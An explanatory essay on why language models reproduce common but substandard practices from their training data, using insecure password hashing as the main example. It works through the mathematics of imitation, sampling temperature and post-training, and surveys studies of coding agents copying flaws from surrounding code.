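# When the Common Practice in Training Data Falls Short of Professional Standards

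## Common practice, professional standards and how a model learns from text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Most of those people were doing ordinary work, which in many fields falls short of professional guidelines. Much published code has well-known security holes, and much online medical advice predates current guidelines. A model trained on this material may reproduce its flaws when nobody asks for something better.

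Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a page where users can register and log in, and doesn't mention security. The code has to keep some record of each password, and careful programmers store a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length and is hard to reverse. For years, tutorials and forum answers did this in one line with an old general-purpose function such as MD5 or SHA-1, and users can log in to a page built that way.

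MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 are too fast for hashing passwords, according to *Hashing passwords safely and securely*, a page in the manual for PHP, a widely used web programming language. An attacker who steals the database can guess a password, hash the guess, compare, and try again. According to a reader's comment under the page, there are about 7.2 quadrillion eight-character passwords, and a machine that tries 100 billion a second gets through all of them in about 20 hours. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt and PBKDF2, deliberately repeat their work many times to slow each guess. If each guess took 10,000 times as long, the 20 hours would become roughly 23 years. Good code also adds a salt, a random value that differs from user to user, so that the attacker cannot look hashes up in a ready-made list or test one guess against every account at once.

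Current guidance rules out the one-line version. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for login systems, require a salt and a password hashing scheme with an adjustable amount of computation, which operators should increase as computers get faster. A draft from the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, rejects both MD5 and SHA-256 for storing passwords.

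A gap between published code and the professional standard does not by itself determine what a model will write. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected programs from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. All the Python programs that stored passwords used a slow hash function.

### Practice and standard

Common practice is what most practitioners in a field do, and so what most examples in a model's training data show. A professional standard is what the field's recognised guidelines, rules or best-informed members require, whether or not most practitioners comply.

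There is some direct evidence of how programmers store passwords. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelance Java programmers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. In the final versions, 12 freelancers used bcrypt or PBKDF2, 17 used a fast hash, and 14 used something reversible, such as Base64, which rewrites the password in a different set of characters. The first submissions were less secure, because the researchers had asked freelancers who stored passwords in plain text to fix it. At least 16 of the 43 had copied their security code from the web, and six of those had copied MD5. The sample comes from one hiring site and is some years old, so it can't represent all programmers.

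Software platforms spread a practice further than any forum answer does, because thousands of websites keep the settings that one team chose. Sophos News (2019) reported on a University of Piraeus study of 49 content management systems (ready-made software for running a website) and 47 web frameworks, which found that 26.5% of them, including WordPress, used MD5. The researchers, Ntantogian, Malliaros and Xenakis, argue in *Evaluation of Password Hashing Schemes in Open Source Web Platforms* that site owners leave such settings alone because these systems are meant to be usable by people who are not developers.

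People who fall short of professional standards often don't know it. One freelancer described MD5 password storage as "almost impossible to compromise". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a study of why developers store passwords the way they do, also describes developers who stored them insecurely and thought they were following best practice. This matters for training data because substandard code isn't labeled as substandard, and a comment above it may well read "secure".

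A federal appeals court in New York dealt with the same gap between custom and care in 1932. The case-law site Go Syfert reproduces Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the court in *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and the evening forecast before the gale warned of strengthening winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of the milder morning report. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither report. Their radios, which they owned themselves and which Hand called "partly a toy", were out of order.

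Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could point out that the business had not generally adopted them. Hand did not accept this. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence is never the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. The court held the tugs liable.

Hand's famous sentence goes further than the case needed. Hand himself said there was no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, so the court could simply side with the more careful owners. *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 decision from Washington State, is a clearer example of a whole profession falling short. Standard practice among eye doctors did not call for routine glaucoma tests on patients under 40, but the court found the doctors negligent anyway. Password storage seems closer to the tug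 case, because a better method was cheap and available, and some freelancers were already using it.

### Why published material falls short

A corpus is the text and code on which developers train a model. It can fall below a field's standard for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Old material outnumbers new. A forum answer stays online and keeps its votes after the guidance changes, which is why Rashidi treats answer age as a major confounding factor on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Even good advice becomes outdated. Another comment under the PHP manual page passes on a minimum of 20,000 rounds for PBKDF2, a figure dated June 2016. The comment also tells readers to raise the number regularly, but anyone who copies the recipe unchanged gets 20,000.

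Bad practice is often easier. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another site's data, but a server's owner can relax that rule for particular sites. Listing the right sites takes some thought, while a single asterisk allows every site and makes the error message go away. One of Rashidi's examples of this habit is an answer with a score of 375. The models seem to have learned it too. Rashidi describes the asterisk as more common in the human answers, but the figures are 25% for the human answers and 32% for the models' programs.

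Bad practice can also be profitable. A company that sells a subscription in one click but makes customers call to cancel will keep some who wanted to leave. Its designers may already know what the guidelines advise, in which case better information would not change the page. Paid programmers have a weaker form of the same incentive. Naiakshina and colleagues offered freelancers €100 for the job, and one wanted €20 extra to add MD5. When they asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted, compared with 12 of 18 when they didn't mention security.

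Good practice is published less often. Companies keep much of their carefully reviewed code private, and hospitals do the same with many of their internal protocols. Secret keys are an extreme case because they should be kept out of code that other people see, so a proper public example can show only a gap or a dummy value. The programs in Rashidi's collection often had a made-up key written directly into the code, which is dangerous if someone ships it unchanged. Rashidi attributes this to the models' tendency to write complete programs, and missing examples in the corpus may or may not have contributed.

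### From corpus to default

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Developers have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word) in an enormous corpus. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is any good. If code that stores a password usually continues with MD5, then MD5 is the right prediction. The right prediction also depends on the surrounding text. A page of security guidance continues differently from a beginner's tutorial, so the same model can learn both practices.

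In post-training, developers can deliberately introduce a standard by training the model further on chosen examples, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards such as passing a test. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes tools whose makers have people rate the security of the code and then train the model to avoid what the raters marked down. Some makers also remove known insecure patterns from the corpus beforehand. But raters can only reward what they notice, and a login page looks and behaves the same whether it uses a fast or a slow password hash.

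A model's default is what it produces when the request does not mention the standard in question. This output can vary between identical requests because it is usually chosen partly by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most probable candidates. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable one, so a practice that is only slightly more probable than the others can appear nearly every time. At higher temperatures, rarer practices appear more often, whether they are better or worse. One answer is therefore weak evidence of a default, and Rashidi collected repeated answers to the same request for most of the models.

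### What to measure a model against

Each field has its own yardstick:

- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is the standard catalogue of types of software flaw; Morkonda and colleagues, for instance, count badly protected passwords under its entry CWE-522.
- The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium, set out what a website needs so that disabled people can use it, such as text descriptions for images.
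- Clinical guidelines are recommendations on diagnosis and treatment from medical societies and health agencies, which revise them as the evidence changes.
- Rules on deceptive design, meaning interface choices that steer users against their own interests, are spread over several laws, among them the European Union's Digital Services Act and US consumer-protection law.

Comparing a model's output with a professional standard shows only whether the output meets that standard. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools 81 Python tasks, each prone to a particular weakness, and checked the resulting code for those weaknesses. All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. The tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

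Rashidi compared models with typical human work by scoring each program on the share of recommended patterns it contained minus the share of insecure ones, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers 0.12, so the models did better than the human answers but still fell far short of the standard. The comparison may be unfair to the human answers, because they averaged 552 characters and the model programs 1,801, and a short answer to a narrow question leaves out a lot that a complete program has to contain. Finished code from paid freelancers would be a fairer comparison, though code from a bank's security team would be much harder to beat.

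The last comparison is between what a model does by default and what it does when someone asks for the standard. Naiakshina and colleagues made a similar comparison with the freelancers. In the first versions they received, 2 of the 22 programmers who had no instruction about security used bcrypt or PBKDF2, against 6 of the 21 who were given one. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) applies the idea to coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot by repeatedly prompting them to improve the security of a login system.

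A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Rashidi's study asked models for code that fetches any web address a user supplies, without mentioning the security risk. The models frequently left out any check on the address, which could let an attacker reach a company's internal systems. If a model adds the check when asked for secure code, it has learned the better practice but doesn't apply it by default, and a line of instruction may be enough. If it still leaves the check out, fixing the problem requires something else, such as better data or further training. Rashidi also gave models insecure code and asked them to repair it. They succeeded 77% of the time, and a recurring failure was to delete the insecure line without adding the proper defence.

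## How training on text turns frequent practice into a default

A corpus usually contains several ways of doing the same job, some good and some bad. A model trained to predict this text learns roughly how common each way is. The sampling temperature and later training determine how much of that variety appears in its output.

### Imitation reproduces the mixture

During pre-training, the model's score is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, averaged over the corpus. Lower is better, and giving a tiny probability to something that then turns up is very costly. Suppose 70% of the programs in a corpus store passwords with MD5 and 30% with bcrypt, and nothing earlier in the file hints at which is coming. If the model gives MD5 a probability of q, its average loss is

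−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.76 when q = 0.9 and 0.69 when q = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, which is MD5's share of the corpus. A model that always wrote bcrypt would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to what 70% of the programmers wrote.

The same holds for any number of sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, treat a corpus as the work of k "experts", which here means anyone who produced data, skilled or not. They assume that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question x. The model with the lowest possible loss is then the plain average of the experts:

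f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y. Their Proposition 1 is that some expert always does at least as well as this model. The reason is simple. If every answer earns some reward, the model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member. If three programmers write secure code 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly does so 60% of the time.

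Real models also make mistakes that appear nowhere in their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pre-training should produce some errors even from an error-free corpus, and they expect more from a realistic one. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Treating a model's output as the average of its sources is therefore a simplification, and on some questions it overstates the model's accuracy.

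### What temperature does to the mixture

Proposition 1 applies when the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are. Lowering the temperature changes them. *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, gives the standard formula, in which a temperature T makes each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). Dividing by the total makes the results add up to one again:

new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

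At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and squaring the probabilities increases the large ones relative to the small ones. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

Lowering the sampling temperature (T) can help when errors are scattered, but it makes an error shared by most sources more likely. If 70% of sources use the same bad form and 30% use the good one, then at T = 0.5 the good form's share falls from 30% to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09 / 0.58, or 15.5%. If 40% use the good form and the other 60% split evenly over three bad ones, its share rises from 40% to 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%.

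| Probability of the good form | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error (30% good, 70% one bad form) | 30% | 15.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Scattered error (40% good, 20% for each of three bad forms) | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |

When most sources are wrong, the effect of a low sampling temperature depends on whether they make the same error. Low temperature favors the most common answer, so it removes scattered errors and entrenches shared ones. Good practice can therefore prevail without a majority, but only if it is more common than any single bad alternative.

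The freelancers whom Naiakshina and colleagues hired are a small, real example. A model that perfectly imitated their final programs (12 with a slow hash, 17 with a fast one and 14 with a reversible method) would choose a slow hash 28% of the time at T = 1, 23% at T = 0.5 and almost never as T approaches 0. But the researchers grouped several functions into each category, and a model has to choose a particular function.

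### Choosing one token at a time

Both worked examples treat a practice as a single choice. A real model writes it as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and the temperature acts on each token separately. This can reverse the result for scattered errors. Suppose the three bad forms are Python's `hashlib.md5`, `hashlib.sha1` and `hashlib.sha256`, and the good form starts with `bcrypt`. Because the three errors all begin with `hashlib`, they act as one shared error at the first token, with a probability of 60% against 40% for `bcrypt`. The good form's probability at T = 0.5 is then 31% instead of 57%, and it approaches zero as T does.

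*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) works through a similar case with just two tokens, a and b. The model starts with a 60% of the time and then nearly always writes another a, while after b it is equally likely to write either token. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves 21.3% for answers that start with b. Squaring them token by token leaves 30.8%, because the first step doesn't account for what follows each token. More generally, according to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), low temperature favours openings with many unlikely continuations, whereas sharpening whole answers favours openings with a few likely ones. Low temperature therefore affects the choice of practice only indirectly, through the choice of each next token, so the outcome can depend on incidental details of spelling.

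### When a model does better than its sources

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings make skill easy to measure. They took human games from the website Lichess, kept only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a model with 50 million parameters on each set. The training data included the moves and the result of each game but not the ratings or the rules. Near temperature zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

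Much of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensible moves until they blunder, and if each blunders differently, favoring the most common move filters out the blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. They counted moves in common positions and found less variety in the sets that included stronger players. They think a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. This is plausible, but variety of moves isn't the same as variety of errors, and stronger players may agree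 more often because they are more often right.

Voting is one way a model can do better than its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it denoising and add two others. In selection, the model draws each answer mainly from the sources that know the subject. In generalisation, it combines facts from different sources into an answer that none of them gave. To study all three, they invented a world of people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it.

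In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and had random wrong beliefs about the rest. The model was more than 80% accurate at temperature zero but stayed near the experts' own level at temperature 1. This is an extreme version of the scattered-error example, because the experts were wrong about most facts but rarely shared the same wrong belief.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a vote may not help. Selection can still work if people write more about what they know. For two sources a and b, their condition is that

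(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b)

must be positive on average over the questions, where "share" means how likely it is that a text on that question came from that source. Proposition 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes equal shares. In the simulation, experts who knew as little as 1% of the facts could produce a near-perfect model, provided that there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects. The simulated experts' wrong beliefs seem to have been random here too, which is an easier test than a field where every outsider believes the same thing.

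Password storage probably doesn't meet this condition well. Anyone who builds a login page has to write code to store passwords, and few of those people are security specialists. The corpus also includes specialists' writing, but a model has to draw on it when the request comes from a beginner.

Generalisation was the hardest of the three. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts from two different experts. The model got 34% right, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guess based on which names often occur together got 20%. Similarly, a model might combine a text on how fast MD5 runs with one on how attackers guess passwords, and arrive at the better practice without having seen it recommended. These results don't show whether models do this when nobody asks about security.

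Majority voting helps little when the voters agree on the wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. These were votes among models rather than among the sources in a corpus, and the result doesn't show where the shared mistakes came from.

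### Does training itself favour correct answers?

Training might filter out errors by itself, because correct answers follow from common rules, while a random mistake has to be memorised case by case. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so the two were equally frequent. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

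Krestnikov's main measure adds up the probability of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced and compares the total with the probability of the correct answer:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer a 59.0% share. On a second corpus with a different design, the share was 59.4%. The preference for correct answers is therefore real but modest. The smaller models showed no preference on the first corpus, although the measure underrates them because they spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training.

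Against the main consistent false rules, the correct answer had no advantage at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, or from 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. (The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability.)

Other studies of contradictory data usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and count how often the correct answer is more probable. By this pairwise measure, the same 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4%. But a model that merely copied frequencies could also score well. If the wrong half of its corpus were split evenly into ten forms, it would assign 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong form, so the correct answer would win every comparison even though the model had no preference for it. Krestnikov confirmed this with a 3.5-million-parameter model by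 raising the number of competing false rules from one to ten. The pairwise score rose from 47% to 90%, while the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%.

The pairwise score still means something, because at low temperature users benefit when errors split up in this way. When Krestnikov always took the most probable token, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

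It would be too strong to say that consistent errors always survive, because one consistent rule was an exception. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer prevailed over it 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A further experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varied the method of choosing one wrong answer from a set of possible ones for the corpus. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was 54.9% in the 474-million-parameter model. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that the model could learn, the share fell to 43.4%. The model still favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer that fit the pattern, with a 65% share when only those two were compared.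 The correct answer's overall share might have fallen because the model learned the pattern or because it was less certain about the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's data can't separate the two explanations.

Frequency had a large effect once correct and false solutions were no longer equally common. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, that share rose to 90%. The pairwise measure is fair here because the false answers took only one form.

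These models are all tiny by current standards, and nearly all the experiments use artificial mathematics, so Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. But using MD5 whenever a password needs storing looks much more like a consistent rule than a random error, and these results give little reason to expect pre-training to remove it.

### Tracing outputs back to the corpus

The idea that models repeat what is common isn't new. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans on which models reproduced falsehoods common among humans. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that how well a model answered trivia questions depended on how many relevant documents its training corpus contained. The models in both studies are long out of date, but newer work examines more closely what happens when documents disagree.

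*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimated how many documents in public corpora supported or rejected each of 12 disputed medical claims, and compared the results with the answers of models trained on those corpora. The two claims with the highest shares of supporting documents were that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer and that magnets relieve arthritis. No answer from the three models in this comparison denied either claim.

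The models' answers correlated more closely with the share of documents supporting a claim than with the number of them. In one corpus, about 330 documents supported the magnet claim and about 46,000 supported a link between vaccines and autism. But supporting documents made up 66% of those arguing for or against the magnet claim and only 31% of those arguing for or against the vaccine claim. One would expect this correlation if models learn a mixture, since probabilities depend on proportions. The evidence is rough, however, because it comes from a dozen claims and a few small models.

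*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 more recent models on 1,094 questions where reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4% of the time and nearly always gave just one of them otherwise. Larger models were much better at recalling at least one answer, but many still left out the other. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 2 billion parameters gave both answers about 2% of the time and only one 17% of the time. With 397 billion parameters, those rates rose to 32% and 59%.

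Pan and colleagues also counted the documents that supported each answer. Having more documents for the common answer was mainly associated with the model recalling the fact at all, while having more for the rarer answer was associated with it giving both. If the same is true of good practice, a model needs many examples of the good practice itself, not just wide coverage of the topic. The comparison is indirect, because most developers don't publish their training corpora and the researchers had to count documents in a substitute corpus. Recalling two dates is also quite different from choosing one way to write a program.

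OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can study it directly instead of using a substitute. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared the verb tenses that OLMo 2 predicted for different years with simple counts from that data. The predictions were closer to the counts than random baselines were.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on flawed training data, lists ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with weaknesses in generated code. Another study examined poorly structured output and suggested uncurated public code as the cause, but it did not measure that connection, and the review rightly treats the explanation as an interpretation.

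### Post-training can sharpen the mixture further

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which can narrow the mixture before the temperature has any effect. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers. Developers then train the model towards the preferred kind, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by the raters' preference for it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. That power can be 10 or even 100. If two forms start out equally common and 60% of raters prefer one of them, a power of 10 raises that form's share to 98%.

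Suppose raters compare two login pages, one with MD5 and one with bcrypt. If they have no preference, the 70:30 mixture stays the same. But raters tend to prefer familiar text, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If only 55% of them chose the more familiar MD5 version, raising those 55:45 odds to the 10th power would cut bcrypt's share from 30% to about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and raters who understood the risk would shift the mixture just as strongly toward bcrypt.

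Small initial leanings can also grow during post-training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks where a model should choose at random and found that models tended to settle on particular outputs after post-training. The output one model favoured before post-training could predict which output a model from a different family settled on, which suggests that the task and the data matter more here than the particular model.

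Rewarding correct answers can move a model away from its most common practice, up to a point. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes a model trained on several sets of worked mathematics solutions, each with its own format. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Reinforcement learning soon moved it to the second format, which worked better. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pre-training data, the model settled on that format instead and performed worse.

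## How the prompt and surrounding material select which practice is followed

The text before password code usually gives some indication of whether MD5 or bcrypt will follow, which the earlier examples ignored by giving each a fixed share of the corpus. A model predicts each piece of text from everything in its input (the context), including the user's request, any instructions and any files it has opened. It therefore imitates the part of the corpus that resembles this context, and that part may be much better or much worse than the average.

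### Guessing the kind of writer

One way to describe this is to suppose that the model guesses what kind of writer or document it is looking at, and continues accordingly:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the context, y is a possible continuation and z is a kind of writer or document. The first factor is the probability that this context comes from that kind of writer. The second is how often such a writer would continue with y. The sum runs over all values of z.

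Suppose a quarter of the programmers in a corpus are careful and use bcrypt 90% of the time, while the rest use it 10% of the time. With no other clues, the probability of bcrypt is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the file already contains a database query that pastes the user's input straight into the command, so that an attacker can slip in commands of their own. If 5% of careful programmers and 40% of the others write queries this way, the probability that the writer is careful falls from 25% to

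(0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.40) = 4%

The probability of bcrypt also falls, to 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13%. A safe query would raise it to only about 38%, because most careless programmers write safe queries too.

The formula is a basic identity of probability, so it holds whether or not a model contains anything like a guess about the writer. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that models learn from a prompt by a kind of Bayesian inference. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) discusses this view alongside its own experiments. Post-training changes the probabilities, so the formula is only a rough guide to how a finished assistant behaves.

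### Old code brings old functions

Software libraries, collections of ready-made functions, offer a way to measure the effect. Their maintainers regularly replace functions and mark the old ones as deprecated, meaning new code should avoid them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, took 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used either the old or the new function. They cut each piece off just before the line that used the function and had seven models complete it.

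The models chose the old function 70 to 90% of the time when the original author had used it, but only 9 to 18% of the time when the author had used the new one. These percentages exclude the large majority of completions, which used neither function. The rate across all prompts was 25 to 37%, which is not representative of either case.

Some clues were explicit. In one example, the preceding lines check that PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0, the release that deprecated the old function. Other clues were only the names of variables and nearby functions. The models tended to have more trouble telling old and new functions apart when their surroundings were similar, though this pattern was loose across the eight libraries.

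Wang and colleagues compared existing code without varying the context around any given piece, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The models may also have seen some of this public code in training and reproduced the next line from memorized text. All seven models, which included GPT-3.5, are now obsolete.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, gave three small coding models contexts from code that used a new function in place of an old one. They sampled five completions for each context and kept the context if at least one completion used the old function, which gave them more than 7,000 cases. These cases show that models can use an old function even when the surrounding code is up to date, but the study can't show how often this happens because it kept only contexts where it did. In one case, one completion used the old function, one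 used its replacement and three took another approach.

A prompt can also state that a library has changed. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, told 11 older or small models about 270 recent library changes. About 75% of the resulting programs adopted the change at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Programs that failed to adopt a change used the old function in only 16% of cases, and more often left out the required function altogether. Repeating old usage is therefore only part of the problem, since a model may also be unable to use a function described in the prompt.

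### Existing flaws as templates

A coding agent is a model that can read and edit files and run commands. It gathers much of its own context by exploring a repository (a project's collection of code). In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether security flaws in a repository's existing code carry over into the code agents write. They ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in the coding tool Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in a similar tool, Codex.

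The first experiment used only Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent wrote the server side of new web applications across 96 tasks, covering 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. The repository was either empty or held up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application by adding or removing specific fixes, and checked that both versions worked. They measured the functional-and-secure rate, the share of attempts in which the new code both worked and withstood a set of attacks.

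Insecure neighbouring applications lowered this rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty repository, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most sensitive, with a 12.5-point gap between the two conditions. The effects are modest, but they occurred without anyone asking the agents to look at the other applications.

The second experiment, with all five agents, used 20 real memory-safety flaws from five open-source projects written in C or C++. Such flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. For each flaw, the researchers blanked out the code where it had been and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the flaw. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project so that it was mostly secure in one version and mostly insecure in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the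 flaw no longer did so.

Here the average gap was 35.4 points, ranging from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with secure examples nearby and 42% with insecure ones. In one task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, the agent read a neighbouring file that did nearly the same job. It wrote code to check that the data would fit in the available space when that file included such a check, and omitted it otherwise.

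The larger gap is partly due to how Sun and colleagues chose the tasks. They picked flaws for which the project contained closely similar code, and the agents had to study the project to do the work. Most programming tasks probably lack such a close template. Copying can also be sensible, since a missing check may mean that another part of the program already does it. In these tasks, though, the researchers had confirmed that the project contained enough information to write the code safely.

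Asking the agents to follow the repository's structure and style, an ordinary request that many teams would consider good practice, strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure existing code. In the web experiment, the harm from insecure surrounding code doubled for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9 points, while secure surrounding code helped all three agents more. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code grew to between 39 and 55 points.

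A warning to be careful with existing code and not bring in its bugs had mixed results. In the web applications, it removed the harm for Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made secure neighbours less helpful than under the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, good or bad. In the C and C++ projects, the warning and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained.

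The worked example above implied that a careless database query should make careless password storage more likely. Sun and colleagues found little sign of such spillover, with only small and inconsistent changes when the neighbours' weaknesses were of kinds that didn't apply to the new application. Weaknesses mostly spread within their own class, and badly protected passwords were among the three classes that spread most. For these agents, then, the hidden z seems to be narrow, such as "a project that stores passwords like this" rather than "a careless programmer". Further training on insecure code can have much broader effects, but that changes the model itself.

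### An experiment that found little copying

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools that includes some experiments. They showed six models either the vulnerable or the corrected version of 200 C and C++ functions. The main prompt asked for a new function in the same programming style that solved a different problem in a different domain. The new functions had the vulnerable version's type of weakness 48.7% of the time after vulnerable code and 45.4% after corrected code. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and the paper concludes that models do not learn vulnerabilities from code in their context.

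| | Sun and colleagues, web applications | Sun and colleagues, C and C++ projects | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Up to five complete applications | A real project with similar code elsewhere | One short function |
| Task | A new application open to the same weaknesses | A missing piece that does a similar job | A function for a different problem |
| Test for flaws | Attacks on the running program | An input known to trigger the flaw | A language model's judgement |
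| Average gap between secure and insecure context | 7.8 points | 35.4 points | 3.3 points |

The change of problem probably explains some of the disagreement. A missing length check can't carry over to a function that has no lengths to check, and in the web experiment, weaknesses that didn't apply to the task hardly spread. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Wu and colleagues also prompted the models to mirror the example's approach to validating input and report similar results.

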